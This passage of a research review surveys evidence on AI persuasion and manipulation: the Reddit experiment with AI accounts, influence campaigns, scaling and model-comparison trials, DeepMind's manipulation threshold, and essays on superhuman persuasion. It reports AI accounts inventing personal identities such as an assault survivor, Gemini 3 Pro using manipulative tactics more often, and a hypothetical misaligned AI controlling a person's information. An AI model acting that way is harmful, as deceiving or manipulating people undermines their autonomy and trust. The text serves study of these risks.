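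The moderators had released the AI's comments, so other researchers could examine what the accounts had done. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. In 43% of these comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. In 44%, it used a vivid case as evidence that something is common, which relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 41%, it appealed to how well something fits a stereotype or a familiar story.

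This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI has used the triggers of known biases on people going about their ordinary lives. But it doesn't show that the triggers worked. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with them won more deltas, and people arguing online also use plenty of anecdotes. The invented identities are a clearer case of manipulation, because readers reason sensibly when they give extra weight to a survivor's account of sexual assault, and the AI took advantage of that.

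Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the experiment's unfairness makes it more realistic, since people who want to manipulate the public will also lie. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, but the setting was also unusually favourable to persuasion, because everyone on r/ChangeMyView has asked to hear the other side.

### Influence campaigns and the 2026 midterms

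Governments that run covert campaigns rarely find such a willing audience. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, meaning that none gained a real following. Many of the operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the watchdog Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts convinced anyone, but cites no measurement of their effect.

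OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, and models have become much more persuasive since then. Companies can also report only the campaigns they catch, which may be the clumsier ones. The Zurich accounts went unnoticed for four months while other users gave them more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.

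This is weak evidence about persuasion by AI. Many other things affect an election, and without the advertisements the Republicans might have done even worse. The laboratory trials also found the largest effects in conversation, which an advertisement doesn't provide. The figures from campaign chatbots are more informative. In one campaign that used them to send text messages, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted.

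### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods (reported in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This saving is useful but small, given that AI can produce arguments for almost nothing.

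The saving isn't larger because the main expense in political persuasion is getting people to listen, whereas in personalised phishing it is writing the message. As an invented example, suppose a campaign pays $3 to get one voter to start a conversation, the conversation costs 10 cents, and one voter in 20 changes their mind. Each persuaded voter then costs $62 (20 × $3.10). Making the AI free would reduce this by only $2, while halving the cost of reaching people would reduce it by $30.

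### The argument from attention

Simon and Tadepalli both conclude that AI persuasion is limited by how much attention people give it. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read long messages full of facts, but outside the laboratory a canvasser has to keep the voter from closing the door, and a chatbot has to compete with everything else on a phone. This could explain why AI has had no visible effect on elections even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that it can outargue champion debaters. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broadest sense.

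The UBI trial supports this argument but shows it is incomplete. Even people who received a covert argument changed their views far less than those who had an overt conversation. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, but it can use only a little of that attention for politics before they notice.

Small effects can still decide close elections. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. The 1% matches the estimated covert effect on the imaginary referendum, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect in a prominent election.

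An effect of that size would also be very hard to detect, because polls that miss by four points can't reveal a one-point shift. Judging by the margin of error in the UBI trial, a similar experiment would need about 37,000 respondents, rather than 2,566, to detect a one-point change in votes reliably. The absence of a visible swing is therefore good evidence against very large effects but almost no evidence about small ones.

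People also use chatbots for years, not weeks. The weekly surveys in the UBI trial showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time, which counts against the idea that the effects of small remarks accumulate. But if the most recent arguments have the most influence, a company could save its arguments for the last few days before a vote.

Users may also give a chatbot more opportunities to persuade them than the low rates suggest. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations in eight weeks. At a rate of 0.5%, such a person would have about a 28% chance of discussing an election at least once. The chance would be lower if most election conversations come from a few enthusiasts, who usually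 have the firmest opinions.

The argument from attention is least convincing for AI systems that choose information or act on a person's behalf. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a capable AI could also target a person's allies and social media until it influenced nearly all the information that person saw. An assistant that summarises the news each morning can influence readers by leaving a story out, without holding their attention through a long debate. The chatbot in the e-book experiment had this kind of control because it could choose which titles to mention, and it steered shoppers far more effectively than a search page did. However, choosing a free e-book matters much less to most people than choosing a government, and the chatbot in the UBI trial did not have comparable control over what people read.

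## Whether more capable systems persuade or manipulate better

The covert chatbot in the UBI trial could add only a sentence or two to a conversation, and they had little effect. If a much more capable system could persuade people in a sentence or two, the argument from attention would fail. Researchers have measured how persuasion changes with language model size and have compared the leading models, but they have much less evidence on how manipulation changes with capability.

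### What size adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 language models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The smallest had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and the largest open one had 72 billion. The researchers gave all 22 open models the same fine-tuning, so that differences in later training would not be mistaken for effects of size. Nearly 26,000 American adults gave their opinion on a policy, either straight away or after reading a message of about 200 words.

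A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in size was associated with a further 2.9 points. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models in the test. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because they were better at the basic task of writing a readable message that stayed on topic and argued for the right side. When the researchers scored messages on these criteria and adjusted for the scores, they could no longer detect a link between size and persuasion. The two most advanced models already had perfect scores, so even larger models could not become more persuasive in this way.

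Predicting the effect of much larger models from these results is risky. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest ones tested, would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. Another curve that fitted almost as well implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. A single short message also gives a model no chance to answer objections, which a more capable model might do better.

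In the British trial of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations and measured scale by the computing power used in the first stage of training. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. At that rate, a developer would need 6.3 tenfold increases (10 ÷ 1.59), or about two million times as much computing power, to raise the effect of a conversation from 10 points to 20.

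But developers can also improve a model without making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, released about eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points the slope predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasion, with a slope of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase and a plausible range from −1.2 to 1.9.

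Studies therefore have to measure the effects of size, later training and instructions separately. A difference between an old model and a new one may come from a change in training rather than size. The small gains from size also don't rule out large gains from other kinds of progress.

### The leading models compared

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven commercial models on about 19,000 Americans. The models argued about raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college tuition charged to state residents. A typical conversation contained 600 to 760 words from the model and 68 from the person.

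In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations with chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier study by a team that included the same three researchers had found no clear difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models. However, the chatbots also had an advantage in the comparison, because people spent longer reading their arguments than watching the video.

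The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models, each arguing against the person's existing view. The table shows the change in the share of people on the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no conversation.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | 18.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | 15.6 pp |
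| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | 14.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | 11.8 pp |

Claude came first overall and Grok last, as in the first experiment. But GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four with the simple instruction and the smallest with the instruction to use facts. The margins of error are wide, mostly because the chatbots were much more persuasive when they argued for a policy than against it, so the exact order in each column is uncertain. The evidence that GPT models do worse with the fact instruction is stronger, because GPT-4.1 also did in the first experiment (12.7 points, compared with 17.1). In the British trial, the same instruction had worked best. A test that uses one instruction for every model may therefore measure how well the instruction suits each model rather than how persuasive the model can be.

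Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate the tactics in each conversation. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, and GPT-5 made many such suggestions when told only to persuade. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced. They are still a reason to doubt that the number of factual claims explains persuasion equally well for every model.

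It is harder to tell whether newer models persuade better than older ones, because the two experiments used different groups of people. Both tested Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points in the first experiment to 6.0 in the second, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9. GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok to 3.8 points ahead. These changes suggest that newer models are more persuasive, but each lead is uncertain by several points, and the first experiment tested only arguments against raising the minimum wage.

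### A threshold for harmful manipulation

None of those experiments measured whether the better persuaders made more use of people's errors. AI companies have begun to test for manipulation to learn when a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets the threshold at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

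The company also sets a lower alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches the main one. If a model reaches the main threshold, the company must document a case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. It recommends protecting the model against theft, but not with the strictest security, because it thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

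Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. The definition contains no numbers, so the company's experts have to judge what counts as a substantial change or a high-stakes context. The threshold covers only misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, so it would not easily cover a chatbot that learned to flatter millions of people because flattery earned good ratings.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with arguments about the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, and the researchers detected no difference between the two models. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro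 was not close to the alert threshold.

However, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both when told to persuade and when told only to help a simulated user decide. It had no detectably greater effect on people, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate gain. With 420 people talking to each model, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points in the share who signed a petition. The result also dated quickly, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced a more advanced model three months later.

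How often models attempt harmful persuasion also depends on how their developers train them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests that asked models to persuade people of extreme positions. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to do so in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later that year, almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the earlier Gemini models. A more capable model may therefore be more or less likely to try to manipulate people than its predecessors.

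### Why influence might go far beyond the human range

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether this has started to happen depends on what counts as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters in typed conversations, but its advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length.

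Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, uses a much broader definition, which includes building relationships, holding people's attention and creating new ideologies. He divides persuasive ability into four tiers: an average person, an average professional, the best people in each field, and a superhuman level clearly above the best people in several important respects. He guesses that current AI falls between the first two tiers, far below the superhuman level.

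Linch also suspects that experiments understate what current models can do. OpenAI had people rate arguments by GPT-4o against those of r/ChangeMyView users, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. In the Zurich experiment on the forum itself, AI accounts reached the 98th. But the Zurich experiment used the best of 16 drafts, let the AI invent identities, and counted changed minds instead of ratings. The gap between the two results may be due more to these differences in method than to any hidden ability.

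*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) gave an early account of how AI might become far more persuasive. One reason is that developers can quickly find out whether an attempt at persuasion worked. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute conversations, after which they could report their opinions. That is about 500 times as many conversations as the British researchers used to train the model that picked their chatbot's replies. Using that model to pick replies added 2.3 points to the effect of open models. Nobody has shown how much a dataset 500 times the size would add.

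Barnes also argues that a system would not have to change someone's mind permanently. It would be enough to become the source they trusted most, provided they came back before the effect wore off. She describes three versions of this:

- A charismatic avatar wins people's trust even though they have been warned that it may lie and show them fake evidence.
- A companion becomes as influential over months as an opinionated partner.
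- An assistant gives such reliable everyday advice that people let it filter their news.

In each case, she requires the system to succeed with about half of its users. She gave a 15% chance that the first would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and a 30% chance for each of the others, but called the numbers "very made-up".

Later experiments support the first step of this argument better than the second. People grew more attached to a chatbot over four weeks, and more willing to follow a chatbot's advice over five days. But the covert chatbot in the eight-week trial barely changed people's views. It did not filter their news or become a close companion, so the trial tested only a weak version of what Barnes had in mind.

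### Persuasion without any manipulation

A system could also become very influential without exploiting any errors. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really benefits them, then show them the evidence. The action can benefit the persuader too. An AI that was much better than people at finding such actions would be superhumanly persuasive even if it never lied or manipulated anyone.

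Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the position had little formal power. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, and many would have preferred different ones. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and arranged swaps that left senators better off. They then owed him favours and had reason to fear losing his future help, even if they disliked him.

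An AI could look for trades among far more people. A group of 100 people has 4,950 possible pairs, while a group of a million has about 500 billion. Each successful trade would also give people a reason to tell the AI more about what they want, which would help it find the next one.

The persuasion trials can't test this argument. Researchers told the chatbots which side to take and gave them nothing to trade, so the chatbots could succeed only by changing people's opinions. A better test would let an AI negotiate on behalf of many people, then measure how much they gained and how much influence the AI acquired. If Binder is right, a more capable system should find better deals, and once people have had time to check those deals, they should still be glad they accepted them.

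Deals that benefit each person who accepts them could still leave everyone worse off. People might prefer that no AI became so powerful, but someone who refuses a good offer loses the full benefit of the deal and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. None of these people is making a reasoning error, so teaching them to recognise manipulation would not help.

### Why there might be a ceiling

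Barnes's essay also gives one of the main arguments against superhuman persuasion. People who were easily manipulated would have done badly throughout human history, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. People faced no similar pressure to be good at advanced mathematics. If the argument is right, AI should overtake people in mathematics before persuasion, and progress so far fits that order better than the reverse. The best models' score on a set of research-level mathematics problems rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, but no persuasion test has shown a comparable jump.

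Political loyalties are also stable. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, despite all the effort campaigns put into persuading them. But campaigns rarely get hours of personal conversation with each voter, and she suspects a chatbot's influence might be closer to a spouse's than to an advertisement's.

Another obstacle is that people differ and their answers are noisy. In the experiment on model size, the effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, more than the gain from a model ten times as large. A system could therefore improve a lot by always picking the best message, but it would have to identify that message first. If people's opinions vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably comparing an average message with one that is 3.4 points better takes about 1,200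 readers of each. A company with millions of users could do this, but it would learn what works on average, which may not work on a particular person. In the British trial, information about the listener added less than half a point.

Feedback on lasting effects is much scarcer than feedback on immediate ones. A system can learn within minutes whether someone changed a survey answer, but learning whether the change lasted takes months. In the trial against expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect faded within months. A system trained on immediate answers could become very good at producing changes that fade. Barnes mentions follow-up surveys and product usage records as ways to get better data, and companies with long-term users are well placed to collect it.

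Reading speed may set a limit sooner. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which would take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. According to Linch, those conversations lasted 8 to 15 minutes. If the number of claims persuades people, the AI already uses much of the available time, so a more capable model can't gain much by writing more and would have to choose better claims. If the ceiling argument is right, new models will improve little in conversations of a fixed length. Clear improvement with each generation at the same word count would be strong evidence against a ceiling.

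Finally, people can hear from more than one persuader. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the first one's false claims more than undid its effect. Two equally capable systems on opposite sides might largely cancel each other out. Binder expects competition to limit what any one AI can gain from its deals, and suggests that a loyal AI could compare offers on a person's behalf. But he doubts the competition would stay even, because the better system could use its money and influence to extend its lead. A rival system also wouldn't protect someone who gets all their advice from one assistant.
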